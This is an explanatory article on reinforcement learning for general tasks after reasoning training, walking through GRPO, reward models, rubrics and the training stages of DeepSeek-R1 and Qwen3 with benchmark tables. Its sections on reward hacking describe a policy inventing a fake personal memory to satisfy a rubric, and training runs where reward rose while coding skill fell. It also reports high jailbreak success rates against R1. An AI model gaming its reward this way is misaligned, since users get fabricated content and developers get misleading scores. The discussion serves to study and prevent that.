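# General-domain reinforcement learning after reasoning training in language models

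## What reinforcement learning beyond checkable answers has to solve

General-domain reinforcement learning is a stage in the training of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A developer has the model answer a wide range of user requests, scores the answers, and then adjusts the model to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely. From 2025 on, several developers added this stage to "reasoning models", which had already gone through similar training on mathematics and programming. In those fields, a short computer program can often check whether an answer is right. No such program exists for much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as letters, stories and advice. The method for adjusting the model carries over almost unchanged, so most of the difficulty is in deciding where the score should come from.

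### Preference training before reasoning models

Developers were scoring open-ended answers well before they trained reasoning models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate model to predict those rankings. This scalar reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter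 GPT-3. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later work moved some of the judging from people to models with written instructions. For GPT-4, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI used classifiers based on GPT-4 itself to detect violations of human-written rules. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, treats Constitutional AI, a safety-training method in which a model applies a written list of principles, as part of the same development.

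### A typical sequence in 2025

Reasoning models kept the old order of imitation first and reinforcement second, but went through it twice. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, set out one such sequence in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

1. Pretraining. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, 14.8 trillion tokens in this case.
2. A small round of SFT. DeepSeek used thousands of examples to give the model's reasoning a readable, conversational form.
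3. Reasoning RL, meaning reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code and logic.
4. A much larger round of SFT, on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning solutions, which DeepSeek sampled from the model of step 3 and kept only if correct. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar work. DeepSeek ran this round on the pretrained model afresh, so whatever step 3 had taught passed on through the examples alone.
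5. General-domain RL, which some reports call General RL. The prompts now include open requests alongside the checkable problems.

Alibaba trained Qwen3 in much the same way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists its stages as a cold start on long worked solutions, reasoning RL, a further SFT stage and general RL, with a separate shortcut for the smaller models. The early stages deliberately excluded open-ended work. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the team removed every query that was hard to verify from the cold-start data, including requests for general text generation. Reasoning RL then used only 3,995 problems. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Some developers order the stages differently.

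DeepSeek's results give some direct evidence that a model still needs a general-domain stage after reasoning RL, because skill at checkable problems did little by itself to improve everyday answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reasoning RL straight after pretraining. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at writing and open questions. In R1's own training, the reasoning RL stage (step 3) raised AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0%, but the score on ArenaHard, where a language model compares answers to open requests, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a similar test, rose modestly from 50.1 to 55.8.

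### One update, step by step

Both companies used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In the vocabulary of the field, the language model in training is the policy, and each response sampled from it during training is a rollout. For one prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts (16 for R1) and gives each a reward $r_i$. It then works out how much better each one did than its siblings, a quantity called the advantage:

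$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts on an arithmetic problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of the two wrong ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that every token in a rollout carries the same advantage. The update therefore lowers the probability of the whole wrong solution, including its correct steps.

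If the software computes the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four, the advantages are ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) mentions this choice as one of the things that affect the estimate. Its formula also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rollouts earn the same reward. In that case every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward, so a problem is useful only if the policy sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

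GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It clips the ratio between a rollout's new and old probability, so that one lucky sample cannot move the policy too far, and it penalises the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm behind InstructGPT, has similar limits but needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

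Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. If one of sixteen attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when eight succeed. Some researchers propose dropping the division because of this bias, but according to the textbook, rare successes on hard problems, which are arguably the most instructive, would then count for less.

The side effect matters more when rewards are no longer just ones and zeros. The formula treats scores the same way however they were produced. If a language model rates four essays 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, as in the arithmetic example. The 0.02 gap between the essays may be noise, but dividing by the standard deviation gives it the same weight as the gap between right and wrong answers in that example.

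### Why rules work, and where they run out

For mathematics, DeepSeek told the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Scores like these are called verifiable rewards. They take little computing power to produce, the scoring stays the same throughout training, and confident prose can't raise them. DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining them takes additional computing power. Wolfe also says that developers can run reinforcement learning for longer when the score is hard to game.

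Rule-based rewards also miss some errors, even in mathematics. DeepSeek's accuracy reward checks only the final answer, so a wrong argument that happens to reach the right number gets the full reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general weakness of outcome rewards.

A request such as "write a condolence letter" has no single correct answer, and two excellent letters may not share a sentence. A program can count the words and check that the right name appears, but it can't judge tact. Such requests were common when OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in their dataset, against about 18% for classification and question answering. Those figures come from one company's customers in the early 2020s, and the mix has surely changed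 since, but the open-ended share is very unlikely to have become negligible. DeepSeek acknowledged in the R1 paper that dependable reward models are difficult to build for tasks such as writing.

### Four sources of reward

Developers have four main ways to score a response. A partly checkable request helps to compare them: "Write a condolence letter, in no more than 120 words, to my colleague Maria, whose father, a keen gardener, has died." Suppose the policy produces four letters. The first is warm, mentions the garden and is 110 words long. The second is made up of stock phrases and is 95 words long. The third is the most moving, but it is 180 words long. The fourth is warm, mentions a garden and is 115 words long, but it is about the death of Maria's mother.

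A rule that counts words gives 1 to every letter within the limit and 0 to the moving letter, which exceeds it. The rule always measures length correctly but ignores everything else, so the update would make the letter about the wrong parent more likely by exactly as much as the good one.

In **a comparison with a reference answer**, a judge (any language model that scores or compares responses) receives the request, a stored answer and the new response. DeepSeek used its V3 model this way while collecting examples for the second SFT round, to sort solutions into correct and incorrect where a rule could not. This works when the stored answer is the only correct one. For open questions, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a graded version, in which the judge rates the response from 1 to 10 against the reference. Given a good stored letter to Maria, the judge should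 catch a new letter that gets the parent wrong. But it may also mark down a good letter for taking a different approach from the stored one, and it can only estimate length unless it is given a word count.

**A scalar reward model.** This is the InstructGPT method, and its score is a preference reward: an estimate of which response people would prefer. The usual training assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

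$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If the warm letter scores 2 and the stock letter 1, the model predicts that people will pick the warm one 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A scalar reward model is attractive here mainly because it can pick up qualities that nobody has managed to write down. But it returns only a number, which doesn't show whether warmth or word count earned the score. Gunjal and colleagues note that preference models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, so the 180-word letter might well get the higher score. Human preferences are also a noisier target than a word count. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings weren't used in training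 with 69.6% accuracy.

A **generative reward model** is a language model that writes out a judgement before it gives a score or a ranking. Without further guidance, it produces one overall mark. It can in principle take account of everything that matters, because it reads the request, which includes both the length limit and the father. But Wolfe lists several biases in such judges, including biases toward longer answers and toward answers from the same model.

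A developer can narrow the judge's task with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues give each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$ and ask the judge for a verdict $c_j$ of 1 (met) or 0 (not met). The rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Another tested method gives the judge the whole list of criteria and has it produce a single rating. This avoids fixed weights but makes it harder to trace the score to individual criteria. A verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with one criterion and a program in place of the judge.

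For Maria's letter, a rubric might require at most 120 words (weight 1.0), condolences for her father (1.0), a personal detail about the person who died (0.7) and no demands on Maria's time (0.3). Assume that all four letters meet the last criterion, that only the stock letter lacks a personal detail, and that the judge makes no mistakes:

| Letter | Word-count reward | Advantage | Rubric reward | Advantage |
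| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm, 110 words | 1 | +0.58 | 1.00 | +1.65 |
| Stock phrases, 95 words | 1 | +0.58 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| Most moving, 180 words | 0 | −1.73 | 0.67 | −0.80 |
| Wrong parent, 115 words | 1 | +0.58 | 0.67 | −0.80 |

The rubric identifies the right letter, which the word counter could not do. But it gives the same penalty for running sixty words too long as for mourning the wrong parent, though no grieving reader would consider these errors equally bad. It also ranks both letters below one made up of clichés. Better weights would fix this case, but the score would still leave out any quality missing from the rubric, such as whether the letter sounds sincere.

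Developers can combine the sources. For example, a program can count the words and a judge can assess the rest. However, developers cannot simply add scores that are on different scales.

### Reward hacking

DeepSeek's R1 paper defines reward hacking as a model exploiting flaws or biases in the reward function to score highly without serving the human intent behind it. The rubric above is open to this because it gives a weight of 0.7 to including a personal detail, and the request supplies only one, the gardening. A policy could learn to invent an afternoon among the roses with Maria's father. The judge would find a personal detail and award the weight, but the user would get a letter about something that never happened.

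This can happen without anyone intending it, because the update makes whatever scored well more likely. If one rollout in sixteen happens to contain an invented memory and scores higher for it, the next batch will probably contain more of them. Longer training gives the policy more chances to find such flaws in the judge, so a flaw that hardly matters when the judge grades a finished model can matter a great deal when the same judge supplies the reward. To limit this kind of over-optimisation, Ouyang and colleagues penalised InstructGPT for drifting from its fine-tuned starting point, but such a penalty also slows real improvement.

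## DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards added at the end of training

DeepSeek guarded against over-optimisation in R1 mainly by using preference rewards only for roughly the last 400 training steps, after reasoning RL and a large round of SFT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models as mirroring R1's recipe. Much of what is known about R1's final stage comes from the DeepSeek-AI team's 2025 *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and its long supplement. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the supplement also disclosed for the first time that R1's training cost about $294,000, on top of some $6 million for the pretrained model it was built on.

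### What the earlier stages left undone

The experimental R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed two languages, and DeepSeek began working on both problems well before it added any preference reward. It sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those with a correct answer and a readable layout, and had DeepSeek-V3, its existing chatbot, tidy them up. Human annotators also rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, and a language model imitated their rewrites to produce more. R1's first, small round of SFT used these examples.

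In the reasoning RL that followed, DeepSeek added a small reward for staying in one language:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words of the reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the language stable throughout training, whereas language mixing grew steadily worse without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read. However, R1 may still reason and answer in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

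General helpfulness needed different data, some of which came from 177,812 general examples in the large SFT round between the two RL stages. For these examples, DeepSeek reused part of V3's SFT data, and for certain tasks it prompted V3 to write some reasoning before the answer. A greeting such as "hello" got no reasoning. DeepSeek also added examples of program repair and web development. It removed reasoning solutions that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs.

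The general examples averaged about 1,420 tokens, compared with 6,094 for mathematics and 7,436 for code, so they made up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens. Most of the text the model imitated in this round was still mathematics and programming.

### The combined reward

For the final RL stage, *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward as a sum of three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{reasoning}} + r_{\text{general}} + r_{\text{language}}$$

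$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}, \qquad r_{\text{general}} = r_{\text{reward model}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The format reward checks that the model has put its reasoning between the designated markers. The formula covers a whole batch of mixed prompts, so a single response does not receive every term. A response to a mathematics problem receives the rule-based reward, while a response to a request for advice receives a score from a reward model. DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and each set had its own reward model. The language term applies to all responses.

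Correctness scores, which are 0 or 1, and reward model scores are on different scales, but GRPO compares a rollout only with other rollouts for the same prompt, so a proof scored for correctness is never compared with a letter scored by a reward model. Scale does matter when several reward terms apply to the same response. For example, suppose four rollouts on a mathematics problem each score 1 for format. Two are correct, with language scores of 0.90 and 1.00, and two are wrong, both with language scores of 1.00. Their totals are 2.90, 3.00, 2.00 and 2.00, so correctness accounts for almost all of the difference in reward.

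Now suppose that all four are correct and that their language scores are 0.98, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98. Their accuracy rewards are equal, so the language scores alone determine the advantages, which are −1, +1, +1 and −1. A gap of 0.02 from any other source would give the same advantages. On problems the policy has already mastered, it therefore trains only on language purity. This may be related to the small loss in coding, but DeepSeek's test of the language reward wasn't designed to check for that link.

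### Training the two reward models

The helpfulness reward model outputs a scalar, like the one OpenAI built for InstructGPT, but a language model supplied the preferences. DeepSeek collected user queries, each with two candidate responses, and asked V3 which response was better. Using the ArenaHard benchmark's prompt format, DeepSeek instructed V3 to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it and correct any mistakes. V3 then had to consider whether each candidate was helpful, relevant and concise, and where appropriate creative, before choosing one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better".

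Language models that compare two responses often favour one because of its position. DeepSeek therefore had V3 judge each pair four times, randomly assigning the labels A and B each time, and averaged the results. It kept only pairs with an average difference greater than 1. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, this rule excludes a pair that gets four verdicts of "slightly better" for the same response, because the average is exactly 1. It also excludes a pair if V3 always strongly favours whichever response comes first and each comes first twice, because the average is 0. DeepSeek also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset, so that the reward model could not simply learn to favour long answers.

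This left 66,000 pairs, all on non-reasoning questions. DeepSeek trained the reward model on them for one epoch. The reward model has the same architecture as R1, plus an output layer for the score.

The filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also means that the reward model learned from clear cases. Scoring is harder during RL, because GRPO samples 16 responses to each prompt from the same policy, and many of those will be close in quality. GRPO's normalisation then magnifies any small differences in their scores.

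The reward model learned to predict V3's judgements rather than human rankings, although DeepSeek describes the reward as capturing human preferences. If V3's judgements favour confident prose or tidy headings, the reward model probably learned the same bias, and the four repeated judgements would not remove a bias unrelated to position.

DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with model-generated responses, each labeled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. The training was pointwise, meaning the model learned to classify each response by itself, whereas the helpfulness model learned from pairs. This suits safety because two answers to a dangerous request can both be unacceptable, and comparing them would hide this.

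The two models also scored different parts of the response. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, the answer that follows the reasoning, because DeepSeek wanted to reward what the user would find useful while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, since harmful content can appear anywhere in it.

The helpfulness model sees only the summary, but GRPO still updates the policy on the reasoning. If a summary scores well, GRPO also makes the reasoning before it more likely, whether or not that reasoning contributed anything. Hiding the reasoning does prevent the policy from earning reward by making the reasoning itself look attractive.

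### The last 400 steps

The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* states that general prompts and preference rewards were used only in the last 400, so the first 1,300 steps continued reasoning RL, starting from the model produced by the large SFT round. DeepSeek kept most settings from the earlier RL stage but lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher values at this point led to incoherent text.

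The last 400 steps were very little training compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps on checkable problems. Each step in the earlier RL stage used 32 prompts. If the last 400 steps also used 32 each, they had room for 12,800 prompts. DeepSeek had prepared about 66,000 helpfulness prompts, covering creative writing, editing, factual questions and role-play, and another 12,000 on safety. Even if every prompt in those steps came from these two sets, the policy would have seen only about a sixth of them.

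DeepSeek stopped early because it found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. The supplement supports this with a chart of a training run of roughly 700 steps with the helpfulness reward model. The reward rises over the run, while the model's success rate on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. The chart's success-rate axis runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the rate fell by at most eight percentage points, but a drop of that size would be serious for a model whose selling point is reasoning.

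The chart is good evidence that prolonged training on this reward did damage, but it is less clear that the damage was reward hacking. The helpfulness model was supposed to measure how useful answers are to ordinary users, and Codeforces problems don't measure that. Programming skill would also fall if training on chat prompts displaced what the model had learned about code, which could happen even with a perfect reward. To separate the explanations, DeepSeek would have needed people to compare early and late answers to everyday requests. If the late answers were no better despite the higher reward, that would have been hacking in the strict sense. The supplement does not identify the flaw that the policy supposedly exploited or show any answers that exploited it.

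Reward hacking and crowding out are both reasons to keep the stage short. Telling them apart matters more when lengthening the stage, because fixing reward hacking requires a better reward model, whereas adding more reasoning problems to the training mix might be enough to fix crowding out.

DeepSeek says that for tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on supervised examples and limited RL to hundreds of steps, and that scaling up RL on such tasks remains an open problem. In its experience, rule-based rewards and rewards from a language model that checks a response against a known answer both held up well against hacking. The language model check worked best when the answer was a phrase or a single sentence, so it offers little help with essays or stories.

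The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that preference rewards were feasible only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's evidence is about how long to use preference rewards, and it reports no run in which they came before reasoning RL.

### What changed at each checkpoint

DeepSeek saved the model after every stage and tested each version. Dev1 is the model after the small SFT round, Dev2 after reasoning RL, and Dev3 after the large SFT round. R1 is the finished model. The last column gives the difference between Dev3 and R1.

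| Benchmark | Scored by | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | Final RL stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open requests) | Model judge | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | +25.5 |
| ArenaHard (open requests) | Model judge | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | +16.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | Program | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | +5.2 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Known answers | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | +1.7 |
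| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Test cases | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | +1.3 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | Test cases | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | +283 |
| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering) | Test cases | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 | +8.5 |

The large SFT round produced its most visible gain on Aider-Polyglot, a 19-point rise that DeepSeek credits to the added engineering data. It helped only modestly with open requests. Dev3 was still slightly worse than Dev1 on ArenaHard, and it trailed V3, the ordinary chatbot built on the same pretrained model, on both judged benchmarks. V3 scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 on ArenaHard. After the final stage, R1 scored well above V3 on both.

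DeepSeek published no checkpoint from the end of the 1,300 reasoning steps, so the table does not show how much of the gain on open requests came from the preference rewards in the last 400 steps. The earlier reasoning RL raised the AlpacaEval score only modestly and lowered the ArenaHard score. If the later reasoning steps had similar effects, most of the gain came from the short preference phase. This inference is uncertain because the earlier RL started from a different model.

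DeepSeek calls the final stage's improvements in mathematics and programming marginal. That is true of AIME, where the 1.7-point gain amounts to about half a problem on a 30-problem test, but not of Codeforces, where the rating rose by 283 points, more than in the two preceding stages together. The Codeforces gain very likely came from the 1,300 steps with checkable rewards, since a chart in the supplement shows Codeforces performance falling under the helpfulness reward.

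The largest gains in the table, on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, also need the most caution. Neither benchmark has an answer key, so DeepSeek had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, compare R1's responses with those of another model. It showed the judge only the final summary to reduce the advantage of long answers. This closely resembles the training setup, in which V3 compared responses using ArenaHard's own prompt format and the helpfulness model also scored only the summary. Using a different model as the judge helps, but a policy trained to score well with one language model following these instructions has an advantage when another is the judge. Some of the 25-point gain may come from that advantage, and it's impossible to tell how much from the published results.

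IFEval avoids this problem because a program checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a limit on the number of sentences. The 5.2-point gain, though smaller, is therefore stronger evidence of improvement. DeepSeek attributes the progress on IFEval to instruction-following data in both the large SFT round and the final RL stage. Even so, R1 scored 83.3, below V3's 86.1.

Human voters also rated R1 highly. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous responses, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, in a ranking that adjusts for style features such as length and formatting. R1's scores on open requests are therefore unlikely to be only an artefact of model judges. Dev3 was never on the site, however, so the votes don't show how much the final stage contributed.

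### Safety after the final stage

DeepSeek published safety results for the finished model but not for the checkpoints, so there is no comparable record for the safety reward. On DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 17.6% for V3. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, the figures rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. A separate filter on DeepSeek's official service lowered R1's figures to 8.5% on the plain questions and 4.3% on the jailbreaks, but the downloadable model doesn't include that filter.

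On HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, R1 without the filter scored 58.0 when the judge received only the final answer and 35.0 when it also received the reasoning. DeepSeek attributes much of the poor result to copyright requests, such as one for the lyrics of a famous song. The gap between the two scores is surprising because the safety reward model had access to the reasoning throughout the final 400 steps. Either that was too little training to make the reasoning safe, or the 106,000 labelled examples did not cover the kinds of request in HarmBench.

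## Qwen3: a final stage covering more than twenty tasks

DeepSeek's checkpoints mix the effect of preference rewards with that of 1,300 further steps on checkable problems. A few months later, Alibaba's Qwen team measured the effect of general-domain RL more cleanly by testing one of its Qwen3 models immediately before and after that stage. The stage, called General RL, was also broader than R1's final stage. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, it covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria.

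### Two modes in one model

The Qwen3 family has eight models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and each can answer in two modes. In thinking mode the model reasons at length before it answers. In non-thinking mode it answers straight away. Alibaba had previously offered separate models for chat and for reasoning, and it wanted one model to do both jobs. Only the two flagships, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B, went through the full sequence:

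1. Cold start. This was a small round of SFT on long worked solutions, most of them from an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The team dropped any problem that its older chat model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could solve without step-by-step reasoning. It also kept the round short, to give the model a way of reasoning and leave the improvement to RL.
2. Reasoning RL. The team chose problems that the model had not seen in the cold start and that were as hard as possible while still learnable.
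3. Thinking mode fusion. This second round of SFT taught the model to answer without reasoning as well as with it.
4. General RL.

Unlike DeepSeek, the Qwen team ran its second SFT round on the model that had just finished reasoning RL, so the fusion stage could have damaged what that model had learned. To prevent this, the team had the model solve the cold-start problems again and used its successful solutions as the thinking examples. The non-thinking examples included code, mathematics, creative writing, role-play and translation. The team assessed their quality with automatically generated checklists, which are similar to rubrics but were not used here to supply a reward.

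Users switch modes by adding "/think" or "/no_think" to a message, and the most recent flag applies. After fusion, the model could also answer from unfinished reasoning if the software cut off its reasoning at a set length and told it to answer, though the team had not trained it to do this.

### What General RL trains

The Qwen team groups the tasks of General RL under five abilities. Instruction following covers a user's explicit requirements for content, format, length or structured output. Format following covers conventions the user may never mention, such as obeying the mode flags and separating the reasoning from the answer. Preference alignment concerns open-ended requests, where the team wanted more helpful, engaging and natural responses.

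For agent ability, meaning the use of external tools, a rollout is a whole interaction. The model calls a tool, a real environment runs the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. The remaining tasks cover specialised scenarios such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and the model answers from them. The team rewarded accurate answers that suited the context, to discourage the model from making things up.

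Many of these tasks have a right answer, or at least a clearly wrong one. For example, a program can check whether the model reasoned when the flag was set to disable reasoning. The "general" in General RL therefore refers to the range of tasks, and only part of the training depends on subjective judgment.

### Three kinds of reward

The team used rules, a judge with a reference answer, and a scalar reward model.

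Rules suit a request such as "list three causes of the First World War as a JSON array" (JSON is a standard format for structured data). A program can check that the output is valid JSON and has three entries, whereas a language model acting as judge might reward a response that only looks compliant. The Qwen team says that well-designed rules are highly precise and prevent reward hacking. The rules do have to be well designed, because one that only counts entries would give full marks for the same cause listed three times.

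For questions with a known answer that can be worded in many ways, the team gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct the stored answer and had it score the response. For example, if the question is at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest and the stored answer is "about 70 °C", a text-matching program would reject "roughly 158 °F", but the model can accept it as the same temperature. The team says it uses this reward to avoid such false negatives.

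The judge was a much weaker reasoner than the models it helped to train, scoring 18.9 on AIME 2024 compared with 81.4 for the finished Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. This gap matters less for judging, because comparing an answer with a stored one is far easier than working it out. But if the stored answer is wrong, the judge will probably penalise a correct response.

The Qwen team trained a scalar reward model on human preference data for requests such as bedtime stories, where a good response could score poorly when compared with a reference answer. This training data was more directly linked to what people like than the data for R1's helpfulness reward model, which learned from V3's judgments. The team says this reward improves engagement as well as helpfulness, but the two can differ. For example, a story that ends by offering three sequels may hold a reader's attention without being any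 better.

The Qwen team did not publish which tasks used which reward, how it weighted the rewards when more than one applied, or how many prompts and training steps the stage took. People outside Alibaba therefore cannot tell how much of General RL depended on human preferences, how the length of its preference training compares with DeepSeek's 400 steps, or whether the reward kept rising after the answers had stopped improving.

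### What each stage changed

The team tested Qwen3-32B after reasoning RL, after mode fusion and after General RL. These are some of its scores in thinking mode:

| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After mode fusion | After General RL | Change in fusion | Change in General RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | +5.4 | +6.6 |
| Arena-Hard (open requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | +2.6 | +4.4 |
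| CounterFactQA (false premises, in-house) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | +10.9 | +6.8 |
| LengthCtrl (writing to a set length, in-house) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| ToolUse (calling tools, in-house) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | +7.1 | +15.1 |
| BFCL v3 (calling tools, public) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

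The difference between the first and third columns includes the effects of both General RL and the SFT in the fusion stage before it. On IFEval, SFT produced 5.4 of the 12 points gained, so crediting General RL with all 12 would nearly double its contribution. SFT also produced most of the gain on LengthCtrl and on CounterFactQA, which tests whether the model notices that a question rests on a false premise.

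General RL made its clearest difference in mode switching. The team's ThinkFollow test inserts mode flags at random into long conversations and checks whether the model obeys them. The score rose from 88.7 after fusion to 98.9 after General RL, so errors fell from roughly one in nine to one in ninety. There is no score from before fusion because Qwen3-32B then had only one mode. Mode switching suits RL with a rule-based reward because RL could penalise the mistakes the model actually made, whereas SFT had shown it only correct switches. The test closely resembles the training task, but this is a minor objection here because users need exactly this behaviour.

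The resemblance is more of a problem for tool use. General RL raised the in-house ToolUse score by 15.1 points but the public BFCL v3 score by only 1.9. ToolUse measures how well the model recognises what the user wants, formats the call and fills in its parameters. The Qwen team may have trained on tasks that look more like its own test than like BFCL. The BFCL gain is probably the safer guide to how much better the model became at using unfamiliar tools.

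Qwen3-32B scored a surprising 86.8 on Arena-Hard straight after reasoning RL. R1 had scored 73.2 at the equivalent point, though the two teams may not have used the same judge. The Qwen team had kept general writing out of the cold start, so the skill must have come from elsewhere. It may have come from pretraining, for which Alibaba had older models write trillions of tokens of synthetic text, including instructions and question-answer pairs. It may also have come from the cold-start solutions, which were generated by QwQ-32B, a model that scores 89.5 on Arena-Hard. General RL therefore had less left to improve than the equivalent stage in R1.

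None of the stage-by-stage scores measures the quality of creative writing, where a preference reward ought to matter most. LengthCtrl uses creative tasks but scores only how close the text comes to the requested length. Alibaba also ran two writing benchmarks on its finished models. Qwen3-235B-A22B scored higher than R1 on WritingBench (8.03 against 7.71) and slightly lower on Creative Writing v3 (84.6 against 85.5).

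### The loss in mathematics and programming

After reasoning RL, Qwen3-32B lost 2.4 points on AIME, 1.9 of them during mode fusion SFT, before General RL began. It also lost 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench, 1.5 of them during General RL. SFT therefore accounts for most of the loss in mathematics and a little under half of the loss in programming, even though the team trained the model on its own correct solutions to protect its reasoning.

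The Qwen team conjectures that training on a wider range of general tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to handle hard problems. It accepted this loss in exchange for a more versatile model. That seems reasonable for a product, since the model lost a couple of points on competition mathematics and gained 12 on following instructions.

The conjecture fits the thinking-mode scores but is harder to reconcile with the non-thinking ones. In non-thinking mode, General RL raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 50.4 to 54.6. If general tasks had weakened mathematical skill overall, the AIME score should have dropped in both modes. The loss seems to be tied to long reasoning. Perhaps the later stages made the model reason more briefly. The team found that the larger flagship scores higher when it is allowed to reason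 for longer, so shorter reasoning would lower scores on the hardest problems. Publishing the average reasoning length after each stage would have helped test this.

Another possible explanation for the loss is that the model got too little practice in mathematics and competitive programming during General RL. The Qwen team's description of the stage doesn't list either among the abilities it trained. R1's final RL stage consisted mostly of checkable problems, and its scores on AIME and LiveCodeBench rose slightly. A second Qwen3 run with mathematics and programming problems mixed in would show whether they prevent the loss, but the team didn't report one.

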